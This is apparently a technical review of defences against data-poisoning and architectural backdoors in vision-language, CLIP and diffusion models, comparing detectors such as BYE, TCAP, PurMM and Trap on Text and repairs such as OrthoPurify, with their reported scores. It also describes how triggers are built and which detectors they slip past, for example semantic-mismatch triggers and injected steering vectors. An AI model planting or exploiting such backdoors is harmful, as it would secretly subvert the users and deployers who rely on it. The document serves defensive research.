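Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a vision-language model on other people's data has an advantage over an auditor who has only the finished model, because they also have the training set. If someone has poisoned it to plant a backdoor, the task is to find the triggered images in it. Companies that sell fine-tuning face this problem because they train models on examples that customers upload.

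Triggers are harder to find in images than in prompts. A prompt has perhaps a dozen words, and a detector such as NaviT2I can mask them one at a time. LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into 576 vectors, called image tokens, and a trigger may affect four of them or change all of them slightly. As with image generators, the examples also have no class labels to group them by, and two good captions of the same picture may share hardly any words.

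### Sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP

CLIP doesn't generate text, so detectors look for backdoors in its embedding space. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, trained CLIP models on poisoned image-caption pairs and examined where the poisoned images fell in that space. The trigger gives these images a strong shared feature, so training clusters them far from the clean images. With a patch as the trigger, poisoning only 0.01% of the pairs gave the attack a 100% success rate.

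This makes a poisoned image easy to spot in a random sample. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains at most one poisoned image 99.5% of the time. A poisoned image is therefore usually the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are distant clean images. A clean picture of a beach usually has similar pictures near it in the batch.

Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, and $N_k(q)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor, a general-purpose score from 2014, compares this distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

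$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac1k\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)} .$$

With $k=3$, suppose a poisoned image has $d_3=0.9$ and its three neighbours have $d_3$ values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.45. The ratios are 3, 3 and 2, and the score is 2.67. A clean image with $d_3=0.3$, whose neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.3, scores 1.07. A score near 1 means the image's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours', and a higher score means the image's surroundings are sparser.

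A refinement called dimensionality-aware outlier detection raises each ratio to a power that depends on how quickly the number of points around that neighbour grows with distance. On a flat surface, a circle with three times the radius contains nine times as many points, so a ratio of 3 means a ninefold difference in density. With a power of 2 for every neighbour, the two example scores become 7.33 and 1.15.

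Huang and colleagues tested nine kinds of backdoor on about 2.3 million captioned web images. With a ResNet-50 as the image encoder, the refined score had an AUROC of 97.1% to 99.9%. With a ViT-B/16, a transformer, it ranged from 70.8% to 96.8%, and the plain distance $d_k$ did better on five of the nine backdoors. The attack with the lowest score leaves the original captions in place, though its backdoor worked only 19% of the time on this encoder. A defender who controls the training can avoid this drop in detection by screening the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on what remains. Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four graphics cards, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two earlier methods. However, the defender must first train a CLIP model on the suspect data, which took about 100 GPU-hours.

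Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retraining from scratch brought the success rate below 1% for most triggers. For the patch trigger, removing 1% was enough. The 10% filter discards many clean pairs. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, only about 230 of 2.3 million pairs are poisoned, but the filter removes 230,000. Accuracy hardly fell, probably because many of the outliers were junk, such as placeholders for pictures that had disappeared from the web.

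The highest scores also revealed a backdoor that nobody seems to have planted. The dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues recovered a trigger pattern for the cake from their own model and from a public model by OpenCLIP, an open-source project. When added to other photographs, the pattern worked 92.4% of the time on their model and 98.9% on the public one.

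The argument from rarity should fail when poisoned images are common. With $k=16$, once a batch contains about 17 poisoned images (1.7%), each would have 16 others close to it. The distances $d_k$ of the poisoned images do shrink as the poisoning rate rises. Yet Huang and colleagues report that detection still works at rates of up to 10%, which this argument doesn't explain.

Such a filter does not help people who receive CLIP as a fixed part of a larger system. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that they often have no access to its parameters or gradients and no clean set of test images.

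In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used access to the encoder's internals to locate the parts that respond to a trigger. They wrote each image's embedding as a sum of contributions from image patches, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, the small networks that follow each attention layer. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads in the last layer, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly affected the perceptrons in several late layers. Some heads in the last layer kept their normal roles, such as representing colour or location, so a defender can repair the affected heads or reject an image that disturbs too many heads. The difference between the two kinds of trigger suggests that attention-based methods will detect patches more easily than faint patterns over the whole image.

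### The entropy of attention

In generative models, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, found that a patch trigger draws most of the attention on the image to itself as the model begins its answer, an effect they call attention collapse. They measure it by entropy. If $a_i$ is the share of attention on image token $i$, and the shares add up to one, then

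$$H=-\sum_i a_i\ln a_i .$$

If four tokens each receive 0.25 of the attention, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. If one token receives 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Over the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5, even attention has an entropy of 6.36. Putting 90% of the attention on one token and spreading the rest evenly lowers the entropy to 0.96.

Their method, BYE (Believe Your Eyes), starts by fine-tuning the model on the whole suspect dataset, so that any backdoor forms. It then runs every training example through this model and records the attention from the first token of the answer to the image tokens, averaged over the heads in each layer. In some layers, clean and poisoned examples look alike. BYE therefore fits two bell curves to each layer's entropies, with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, and keeps the layer only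 if

$$\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\ge 2 .$$

With means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 0.5, the value is 2.83, so the layer qualifies. BYE averages each example's entropy over the qualifying layers, divides the examples into two groups and discards the group with lower entropy. The defender then repeats the fine-tuning on the rest. The method needs the training data and the model's attention maps, but no clean examples and no labels showing which examples contain a trigger.

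Rong and colleagues tested BYE on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, using four datasets of questions or captions. They poisoned 10% of the examples, using a small black square in the centre of the image as the trigger. BYE's F1 score ranged from 87.4% to 99.6%. Without BYE, the trigger worked 77% to almost 100% of the time. After they applied BYE and retrained the models, it worked at most 1.4% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 6.9% to 12.4% of the time on InternVL2.5.

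The number of poisoned examples BYE misses doesn't predict well how often the trigger still works. On a set of satellite images, BYE missed about 2 of 1,000 poisoned examples with InternVL2.5, and the trigger still worked 7.2% of the time. On a captioning dataset, it missed about 197 of 1,000 with LLaVA-1.5, but the trigger worked only 1.4% of the time.

BYE's F1 on one dataset was 96.7% with the standard square patch, 93.6% when the square's position varied, 87.2% with a checkerboard patch and 83.4% with several patches per image. These tests all used patch triggers. *EntropyScan* (2026) uses the entropy of visual attention to detect backdoored models rather than to filter data.

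### How the model divides its attention

The entropy formula explains why BYE should miss other triggers. If all the attention on the image goes to a trigger covering $m$ tokens, the entropy can't exceed $\ln m$. On a square image, the black square touches four of LLaVA-1.5's tokens, so the limit is 1.39. A pattern blended into the whole image covers all 576 tokens, so the limit is 6.36, the same as for a clean image. In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) make this argument and propose a measurement that doesn't depend on where in the image the attention goes.

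TCAP (Tri-Component Attention Profiling) divides the input into the system text (including the instructions and the fixed markers of the chat format), the image and the user's question. For every attention head, it adds up the attention that the first token of the answer gives to each part. On a clean example, a head might give 50% to the system text, 30% to the image and 20% to the question. Liu and colleagues found that a trigger sharply changes this division in a few heads, mostly in deep layers. Attention moves from the system text to the image in some of these heads and in the opposite direction in others.

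They suggest that heads of the first kind pick up the trigger and bypass safety instructions, while the others keep the output coherent. The experiments don't test this explanation. The target output was a harmless fixed phrase, so the attack didn't need to bypass any safety instructions.

TCAP finds the affected heads by measuring how much of their attention goes to the system text, because that text is the same in every example. For each head in the last eight layers, it fits one to five bell curves to these shares of attention and separates out a minority group of examples. It ranks the heads by how little this group overlaps with the rest, and the top ten vote on whether each example is poisoned. The Dawid-Skene model, a statistical method for combining labels from unreliable annotators, uses the pattern of votes to estimate each head's error rates and the probability that each example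 is poisoned. TCAP discards examples with a probability above 50%. Like BYE, it needs the training data, the attention maps and a second round of fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three models of about eight billion parameters each. They used 6,218 science questions, poisoned 10% of them and tried five triggers. BadNets adds a patch, Blend overlays a faint second image, SIG adds a wave pattern, WaNet warps the picture slightly, and FTrojan alters its fine detail. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

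| Attack | BYE, InternVL2.5 | BYE, LLaVA-NeXT | BYE, Qwen3-VL | TCAP, InternVL2.5 | TCAP, LLaVA-NeXT | TCAP, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.9 | 6.7 | 25.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 96.4 |
| Blend | 0.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 98.3 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| SIG | 9.9 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 92.1 | 89.7 | 86.8 |
| WaNet | 4.0 | 8.4 | 16.6 | 99.2 | 81.6 | 93.4 |
| FTrojan | 9.6 | 9.2 | 17.3 | 85.2 | 88.2 | 82.9 |

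Flagging every example would score about 18%, and BYE falls below that in 13 of the 15 cases. A faulty reimplementation probably doesn't explain the low scores, because BYE scores 97.9% for a patch on InternVL2.5, close to the 95.1% that Rong and colleagues measured on the same dataset. On Qwen3-VL, BYE caught nearly all the images with patches but also discarded about two thirds of the clean ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that newer models don't necessarily concentrate their attention on a patch, which is the effect BYE was built to measure.

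A filter that removes clean examples and keeps poisoned ones can do more harm than leaving the data alone. BYE did this with Blend on LLaVA-NeXT, and the retrained model answered none of the clean science questions correctly and produced the target for every triggered image.

After TCAP and retraining, the Blend trigger worked at most 6.2% of the time in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen3-VL on the science questions, where about 44 poisoned examples remained and the trigger worked 15.6% of the time. For triggers in the question, TCAP's F1 was 100% when the trigger was the word "Hello!" at the start and 87.6% to 99.9% when it was a sentence structure.

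For some triggers, detection depends heavily on the number of voting heads. On LLaVA-NeXT with SIG, F1 was 1.4% with six heads, 62.1% with eight, 89.7% with ten and 79.7% with twelve. For BadNets, any number from eight to fourteen gave 99.3%. As with SET, the defender has to trust the default setting, here ten heads. Detection is also harder at lower poisoning rates. F1 on SIG fell to 81.8% with 5% of the examples poisoned, and the rate in the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark is only about 1%.

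The choice of target may have made BYE and TCAP look better than they are. In each set of tests, the poisoned examples shared one fixed answer, such as "Backdoor Attack!". Where the normal answers are single letters, a search for repeated phrases would find these examples without any attention maps. Both methods also measure attention just as the model begins this unusual phrase, so the tests don't show whether attention would change as much if the target were an ordinary wrong answer, such as B in place of C.

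### Cleaning the image while the model answers

A company that only runs a model may not have its training data. *PurMM*, which Jiang, Liang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, instead removes the suspicious part of an image when the model is used. The paper's attention maps showed that shallow layers treat triggered and clean images similarly, while deeper layers concentrate attention on the trigger. This would explain how a model can keep its normal abilities and still respond to the trigger.

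PurMM works in three steps:

- In every layer, it averages the attention that each image token receives from later tokens, clusters the tokens by this average and marks the cluster with the highest mean.
- Marking tokens in all layers selects too many, so it keeps only those marked in the deeper half of the model and any marked tokens next to them on the image grid.
- It sets the vectors of these tokens to zero and runs the model again.

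The defender needs access to the attention maps and image vectors, but doesn't need to know the trigger or retrain the model. Jiang and colleagues tested PurMM on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, with a black square as the trigger and 10% of the training images poisoned. They report that the attack's success rate dropped sharply, that the model gave correct answers again once the trigger was gone, and that performance on clean images held up.

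PurMM does not check whether an image contains a trigger. Every image has a most-attended cluster, so the method removes something from clean images too, possibly the part the question is about. A question about one small detail, such as the number on a street sign, would be a harder test than a general caption.

Other defences intervene at the same stage. CleanSight, from *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), also works on attention instead of pixels and brought attack success rates close to zero in question answering and captioning. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Wan, Li and colleagues found that masking selected image tokens can neutralise a backdoor in models that fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right.

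### Comparing each layer with the next

A defender can also follow the hidden state, the set of vectors that each layer passes to the next. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) does this to detect backdoors in a model's code. In the backdoors studied, extra lines in the model's definition add a fixed vector to the hidden state at one layer whenever the text contains the trigger. Without the trigger, the model computes exactly what it did before the lines were added. Reading the code is an unreliable way to find these lines. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 machine-learning practitioners four model files, two of which had a backdoor, and only one person found either backdoor, even after a warning.

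Their detector computes the cosine between the hidden states of each pair of consecutive layers. Suppose a state of (1, 0) normally becomes (1, 0.1) at the next layer, which gives a cosine of 0.995. If the backdoor adds (0, 1), the next state is (1, 1.1) and the cosine drops to 0.67. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, then learns from clean examples which sequences of cosines are normal. It repeatedly splits the data at random and treats an example as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

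On BLIP, a model used here for image search, the detector found 1,386 of 1,500 altered cases and wrongly flagged 9.93% of the clean ones. On Qwen3-VL, where it uses three cosines for each of 36 layer transitions, it found all 500 altered cases and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the clean ones. If one query in a thousand contained the trigger, the detector would raise about 107 false alarms for every trigger it found on BLIP and about 26 on Qwen3-VL.

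Briglia and colleagues traced alerts to the trigger word by testing which part of the text contributed most to the anomaly. This identified the word in 94.0% of cases on BLIP and 99.8% on Qwen3-VL. They caution that the detector is calibrated to the backdoors they tested, which shift the hidden state at a single layer. They tested triggers in text, not images. The results also don't cover backdoors that come from poisoned data.

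### Scrambling the question

Trap on Text examines the model's answers rather than its internal computation. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on BYE, observed that a backdoored model tends to give the same answer to any question when the image contains a trigger. Trap on Text replaces every token of the question with a random one and compares the model's answers to the original and randomized questions.

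It first looks for a phrase that appears in both. Asked how many cats are in a picture, a model may answer "two cats", but it has little reason to repeat this when the question is gibberish. If the trigger forces a refusal, the model refuses both times. When the answers share a phrase, the method compares how confident the model was. It computes the entropy of the probabilities for each next token, averages it over the original answer $a$ and the new answer $\tilde a$, and takes the gap:

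$$\mathrm{gap}=\left|H(a)-H(\tilde a)\right| .$$

Scrambling the question might raise the average entropy from 0.3 to 2.1 on a clean image, a gap of 1.8, but only from 0.05 to 0.07 on a triggered one. Trap on Text flags the input when the gap is below a threshold.

This method requires the next-token probabilities, but no weights, attention maps or clean reference data. A company running the model has those probabilities, but a customer of a closed service may not. Rong and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B and report that it greatly reduced attack success while accuracy on clean inputs stayed high.

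The test assumes that a normal answer depends on the question. This assumption is less reliable for captioning, because a model may give a picture of two cats much the same caption whether or not the instruction makes sense. Only the confidence check can then prevent a false alarm. The test cannot detect a trigger in the question, because replacing the words removes the trigger.

### When the trigger is a mismatch

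Some triggers add nothing noticeably out of place to the image or the text. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes BadSem, an attack whose trigger is a contradiction between the two. For example, a question about a red curtain activates the backdoor if the curtain in the picture is white. If the question matches the picture, the model answers normally. The attack worked more than 98% of the time on average across four models. A user who misdescribes an image by accident, for instance because they are colour-blind, could set off the backdoor without knowing that it exists.

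Zhong and colleagues tried two defences, one based on the system prompt and one on further fine-tuning, and neither stopped the attack. BYE was tested only on patches, and TCAP on image patterns and text triggers, so how well attention methods would handle a mismatch has to be inferred from what these methods measure.

BYE would probably detect this backdoor poorly. In Zhong and colleagues' attention maps, the backdoored model focuses on the parts of the image involved in the mismatch, in this case the curtain. A clean model would also attend to the curtain if asked about it. The attention entropy might be low, but an ordinary question about a small object would lower it too, so BYE could not reliably distinguish the two cases.

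PurMM could make matters worse. If it removes the most-attended tokens, the model loses the information about the curtain that it needs for a correct answer, and a question about a red curtain still doesn't match the picture.

TCAP has a better chance of detecting BadSem, because it doesn't depend on attention concentrating in one place and has already detected a trigger based on sentence structure. It would work only if the contradiction changes how much attention some heads give to the system text. That is possible, but TCAP's success with triggers contained entirely in the question or the image is weak evidence for it. Trap on Text would probably fail, because random words remove the contradiction, so the model's answer changes as it would for a clean input.

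In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the trigger is a concept already present in the image, and the attacker changes only the label. The neighbourhood score may miss this attack because it relies on an artificial feature to separate poisoned images from clean ones. Unaltered photographs of a common object have many clean lookalikes, so their neighbourhoods may be just as crowded as those of clean images. The poisoned examples may also be hard to tell from ordinary labelling mistakes.

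## Removing a backdoor from the weights

A defence such as PurMM can stop a trigger from working on one input, but the backdoor stays in the model. Anyone who wants to go on using the model safely without checking every input has to change its weights. Such a repair can have three aims:

- Stop the trigger from working, so that a triggered input no longer produces the target. The attack success rate measures this.
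- Remove the change in the weights that supports the trigger. If that change is still there, a little further training may bring the backdoor back.
- Restore the original representations, so that the model handles every input as it did before the attack. A low attack success rate says nothing about this, because a model that draws grey mush for every prompt never draws the target either.

Most removal methods pursue the first aim directly, and tests of them show how often the other two fail.

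### Editing the trigger word

T2IShield's halving search narrows the trigger down to a single token, which may be only part of a trigger phrase. Wang and colleagues then erase that token as a concept by editing the model to represent it like an empty prompt, which should leave the other words to determine the picture. They tried two existing editing tools: ReFACT, which changes the text encoder, and UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which changes the cross-attention layers. They tested 16 triggers from Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, with 100 prompts for each. They measured the attack success rate and used CLIP to measure how closely each picture resembled the one for the same prompt without the trigger.

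| | No edit | UCE | ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 97% | 20% | 1% |
| Similarity to the picture without the trigger | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

UCE's results on Rickrolling show most clearly that a method can meet the first aim without meeting the third. UCE cut the attack success rate to zero for all eight triggers, but average similarity rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, so the pictures were hardly any closer to what the prompts described. Wang and colleagues suggest that a meaningless trigger, such as a single odd letter, is harder to isolate in the cross-attention layers than in the text encoder.

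ReFACT did much better on both measures, but on VillanDiffusion it can't have removed the backdoor itself, because it changes only the text encoder's output for the trigger word and leaves the LoRA weights that hold the backdoor unchanged. An input that reproduced the original output could presumably still activate the backdoor.

Both tools work less well against other attacks. In the *Backdoor Sentinel* experiments, ReFACT cut BadT2I's success rate from 100% to 0.5% when the trigger was one token, but only to 74.5% when it was a sentence. UCE stopped both versions but damaged the model's benign pictures. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The FID between the backdoored model's benign pictures and a clean model's rose from 39 to 129 after UCE removed the one-token trigger.

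Matching an empty prompt does not fully undo EvilEdit. In these experiments, the trigger "beautiful dog" produced a zebra, and erasing the phrase removes the zebra without restoring the dog. UCE lowered the attack's success rate from 46.8% to 0.6% but raised the distance on benign prompts from 36 to 112. Chen and Zhu also argue that trigger editing does not remove semantic drift.

### Using the model's own clean output

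Training a model to ignore a trigger and still draw the rest of the prompt correctly requires an example of the right output. A backdoored model can often supply one itself, because it still draws a normal picture when the trigger is absent. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a method called SKD-CAG (Self-Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Attention Guidance). Distillation trains one network, the student, to copy another, the teacher. Here both are copies of the backdoored model. The teacher receives a prompt such as "a majestic castle on a hill", the student receives the same prompt with the trigger added, and training adjusts the student's denoiser until it responds as the teacher does.

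The student has to match the teacher in two ways. One is the predicted noise, and the other is the cross-attention map of each token. Write $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{attn}}$ for the average squared differences in each. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{attn}},$$

with $\alpha=0.5$ in the main tests. The trigger itself has no map in the teacher's run, so the method has to invent one for the student to copy. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention over the picture, a black image, which reduces it to nothing, and the map of a random word.

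The method was tested on two BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4, one that adds a patch to pictures and one that turns them black and white. For each backdoor, people looked at the pictures generated from 100 triggered prompts and counted those that didn't show the backdoor's effect.

| Method | Patch removed (%) | Style removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept erasure | 20 | 59 |
| Fine-tuning on the original images | 97 | 81 |
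| Distillation without attention maps | 97 | 90 |
| SKD-CAG, random noise | 100 | 85 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98 | 93 |
| SKD-CAG, random word | 45 | 76 |

With 100 prompts, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The attention maps therefore add little to the removal rate. They seem to help keep the rest of the picture close to the original. Without them, the patch disappeared but the rest of the picture changed considerably. This evidence comes from sample pictures, because the automatic score in the tests measures how good a picture looks, not whether it is the right one.

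Copying the attention maps alone isn't enough to remove the backdoor either. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, so that the student copied only the maps, the patch remained in all 50 test pictures. A cross-attention map may reveal this backdoor, but correcting the map doesn't stop the denoiser from drawing the patch.

SKD-CAG requires at least part of the trigger. The patch backdoor's full trigger was "New Trigger". Training against "New" alone removed the patch in 99% of cases, and training against "Trigger" alone removed it in 95%. This helps when a search finds only one token. Training against a real word carries a risk, though, because a model that learns to ignore "new" may also ignore it in "a new car".

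SKD-CAG needs no clean reference model, which makes it practical for a heavily fine-tuned model. However, its teacher is the compromised model, so if the attack has already degraded that model's responses to benign prompts, the student learns the degraded responses. The method can remove the trigger's effect, but it cannot restore the model's behavior from before the attack.

An earlier method from the same team leaves even more of the backdoor in place, because it corrects the picture rather than the weights. Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning*, find the regions of the unfinished picture that the trigger affects and blend in the same regions from a run without the trigger. They report removing every patch.

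Wan and colleagues also use a backdoored model's own answers to repair it, building on their finding that hiding certain image tokens can switch off a backdoor in a multimodal diffusion language model. Their method, DiSP (Diffusion Self-Purification), scores each image token by how much hiding it would change the model's first predictions, and hides the top-scoring 30% or 50%, depending on the model. With these tokens hidden, the backdoored model writes new answers for the whole training set, and the defender fine-tunes it on them. Across two models and three kinds of target, the attack success rate fell from 90–98.5% to at most 1.5%, and accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed. Hiding random tokens instead left the attack success rate at 88% or more.

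DiSP keeps the triggered images and pairs them with normal answers. Fine-tuning on clean examples alone can leave the backdoor in place, because those examples don't contain the trigger and so don't train the model to stop responding to it. Even when every poisoned example was removed, which no real filter could do, the attack succeeded 74.5% to 95% of the time on one of the models after fine-tuning on the rest. But DiSP requires the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads a finished model won't have.

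### Repairing only the affected denoising steps

*Backdoor Sentinel* combines detection and repair, and doesn't need to know which words form the trigger. Its detector watches the noise that the model predicts at each denoising step. With a benign prompt, the prediction changes little from one step to the next. A trigger pulls the picture towards the target, which makes the prediction jump at certain steps. For a prompt $c$, the detector measures the jump as the mean squared difference between adjacent predictions:

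$$\mathrm{TNC}_t(c)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big).$$

The detector compares the prompt's value at each step with the values for 500 benign prompts at the same step. If the benign values have mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, the threshold is $\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$, and a single value above it flags the prompt. Because checking many steps gives many chances of a false alarm, $k_t$ ranges from 2.5 where benign prompts vary most to 6 where they vary least. For example, if $\sigma_t$ ranges from 0.001 to 0.005, a step with $\sigma_t=0.003$ lies halfway, so $k_t$ is 4.25 and the threshold is 0.01275 above the mean.

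The average AUROC over five attacks was 90.8%. AUROC was 100% on VillanDiffusion and about 96% on BadT2I, but only 80.4% on EvilEdit and 81.3% on a personalisation backdoor. The detector needs the noise predictions but not the weights, so an outside auditor could run it on logs from a company that keeps its model secret. It also reports the steps at which the jumps occurred, which the repair uses.

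The repair starts from a single flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original wording, so whatever the trigger is, it stays in. A reference model and the backdoored model each draw a picture for every version. The backdoored model then trains on both sets, with two goals:

- When it receives a noisy version of the reference picture, it should predict the noise correctly, which steers it towards the normal picture.
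- Its predictions for the reference picture and for the backdoored picture should point in different directions, which is meant to break up the path to the target.

Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found anomalies, which is the first 20% for BadT2I and the first 60% for EvilEdit and the personalisation backdoor. It takes 50 steps, or about three minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

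Across four attacks, the average success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%. Spreading the same 50 training steps over the whole process left the rate at 29.7%, and dropping the second goal left it at 39.2%. The reference pictures also solve the missing-dog problem, since they show what the prompt should have produced. For EvilEdit, the FID between triggered pictures and those of the reference model was 134 before any repair, 116 after UCE and 60 after this repair.

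For three of the four attacks, the repair that stopped the trigger also moved the model's pictures on benign prompts slightly further from the clean model's. On EvilEdit, for example, the distance rose from 36.3 to 44.4. The average across all four attacks barely changed, from 42.9 to 42.4, because the distance fell by a large amount for the personalisation backdoor.

The reference model only has to generate normal images for the flagged prompt, which a person can check by looking at a few, so it doesn't have to be certified clean. The experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference, even for repairs to the larger Stable Diffusion XL. A second backdoor with a different trigger would probably survive, because the repair trains on variants of one prompt and the defender has no flagged prompt for the other trigger.

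### The directions that hold the backdoor

All these repairs rely on evaluating the model's outputs. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead look for the backdoor in the weights and remove it. Their method, OrthoPurify, is for generative vision-language models fine-tuned from a public base model.

For each weight matrix, let $W_{\text{pre}}$ be the original version and $W_{\text{bd}}$ the suspect one. The update is everything that fine-tuning changed:

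$$\Delta W=W_{\text{bd}}-W_{\text{pre}} .$$

It contains what the model legitimately learned and, if there is a backdoor, the change that supports it. Singular value decomposition splits the update into simple parts:

$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots$$

Each part of the update responds to one direction in the layer's input, $v_i$, and adds a multiple of $u_i$ to the output. Its strength is $\sigma_i$, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. OrthoPurify uses the input directions of the ten strongest parts to summarize what the update responds to.

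Next it needs to know which of these directions ordinary fine-tuning would have produced. The defender takes the original model and fine-tunes it briefly, for eight steps on 64 clean examples, then extracts the ten strongest directions of that update too. Comparing the two lists item by item would be misleading, because the same space can be described by many different sets of directions. OrthoPurify therefore computes principal angles, which compare the spaces as wholes. If the columns of $V_{\text{bd}}$ and $V_{\text{pb}}$ hold the two sets of directions, then

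$$V_{\text{bd}}^{\top}V_{\text{pb}}=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_{10})\,Q^{\top},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are rotations within each space. A floor and a wall illustrate what the angles $\theta_i$ mean. Both planes contain the line where they meet, so the first angle between them is 0°. The other direction in the wall points straight up, which no direction on the floor comes near, so the second angle is 90°.

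Yang and colleagues compared backdoored and clean versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B in this way, using the five strongest directions and six attacks, including BadNets, TrojVLM and VLOOD. For every attack, most angles were below 30°, so the two updates pointed in largely the same directions, but one angle was above 70°. The strengths $\sigma_i$ were almost identical with and without the backdoor. Each attack had turned part of the update in another direction without making the update larger, which Yang and colleagues call hijacking.

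OrthoPurify treats every direction with an angle above 50° as hijacked, collects these directions as the columns of a matrix $D$, and removes them with one projection:

$$W_{\text{pur}}=W_{\text{bd}}-\Delta W\,D\,D^{\top}.$$

If a single-row matrix has an update of (3, 4) and the hijacked direction is (0, 1), the update's component along that direction is 4, so the projection subtracts (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0). If the original weights were (1, 1), the suspect model has (4, 5) and the repaired one has (4, 1). The repair keeps the change fine-tuning made to the first weight and restores the second to its original value.

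OrthoPurify can use just eight steps of fine-tuning, far too few to produce a good model, because it needs only the directions. The update after $T$ steps is proportional to the average of $T$ gradients, and its random error is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. By a standard result, the error in the directions is at most this random error divided by the gap in strength between the directions kept and those left out. Going from two steps to eight therefore halves the limit. This assumes the gradients are independent draws from one distribution, which is reasonable only while the weights have hardly changed. In the experiments, two steps gave hijacked directions with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to those found with a fully trained clean model.

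### Taking the directions out

Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify against all six attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in both captioning and question answering. Before the repair, the triggers worked 82% to 100% of the time. Afterwards, none of the 512 triggered images in each of the 24 tests produced the target phrase. Results were similar when the attack had altered the whole model rather than just the adapter. The highest remaining rate was 6.8%, for a backdoor in the image encoder, where clean images already produced the target 2.7% of the time.

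The choice of directions matters more than the number removed. Removing the same number of directions, chosen at random from the ten, gave average backdoor success rates of 37% to 71%, and individual runs ranged from 0% to 100%. Removing the directions that agreed best with clean fine-tuning left three of the six backdoors working more than 70% of the time and made the captions worse.

When Yang and colleagues kept only the hijacked directions and removed the rest of the update, the attack success rate was low. They attribute this to the backdoor also using the legitimate part of the update. LLaVA's adapter has two layers, so a hijacked direction in the first can affect the answer only through the second, and fine-tuning has changed both together. With the rest of the update removed, the trigger may still set off a signal, but the layers that turned it into the attacker's phrase are back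 to their old values. In the small example, the backdoor needs both the 3 and the 4, so it fails when only the 4 is kept.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) treats the backdoor and the model's normal behaviour as two tasks that are ideally separable in the weights, so that subtracting the backdoor leaves normal behaviour intact. OrthoPurify's results support subtracting the backdoor, but they also suggest that it is not a self-contained task.

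To check the second aim, Yang and colleagues measured how much of the update along the hijacked directions survives a defence. With $\Delta W'$ for the update after the defence, and sums over all layers, the share is

$$r=\frac{\sum\lVert\Delta W'D\rVert_F^2}{\sum\lVert\Delta WD\rVert_F^2}.$$

In the example, this energy is $4^2=16$ before the projection and 0 after it. On the real models, OrthoPurify left at most 17% of the energy. Four earlier defences, which fine-tune the model on clean data or prune suspicious neurons and channels, left at least 93%, and some increased the energy. A method designed to remove these directions will tend to score well on this measure, so the result also needs evidence from the models' behaviour.

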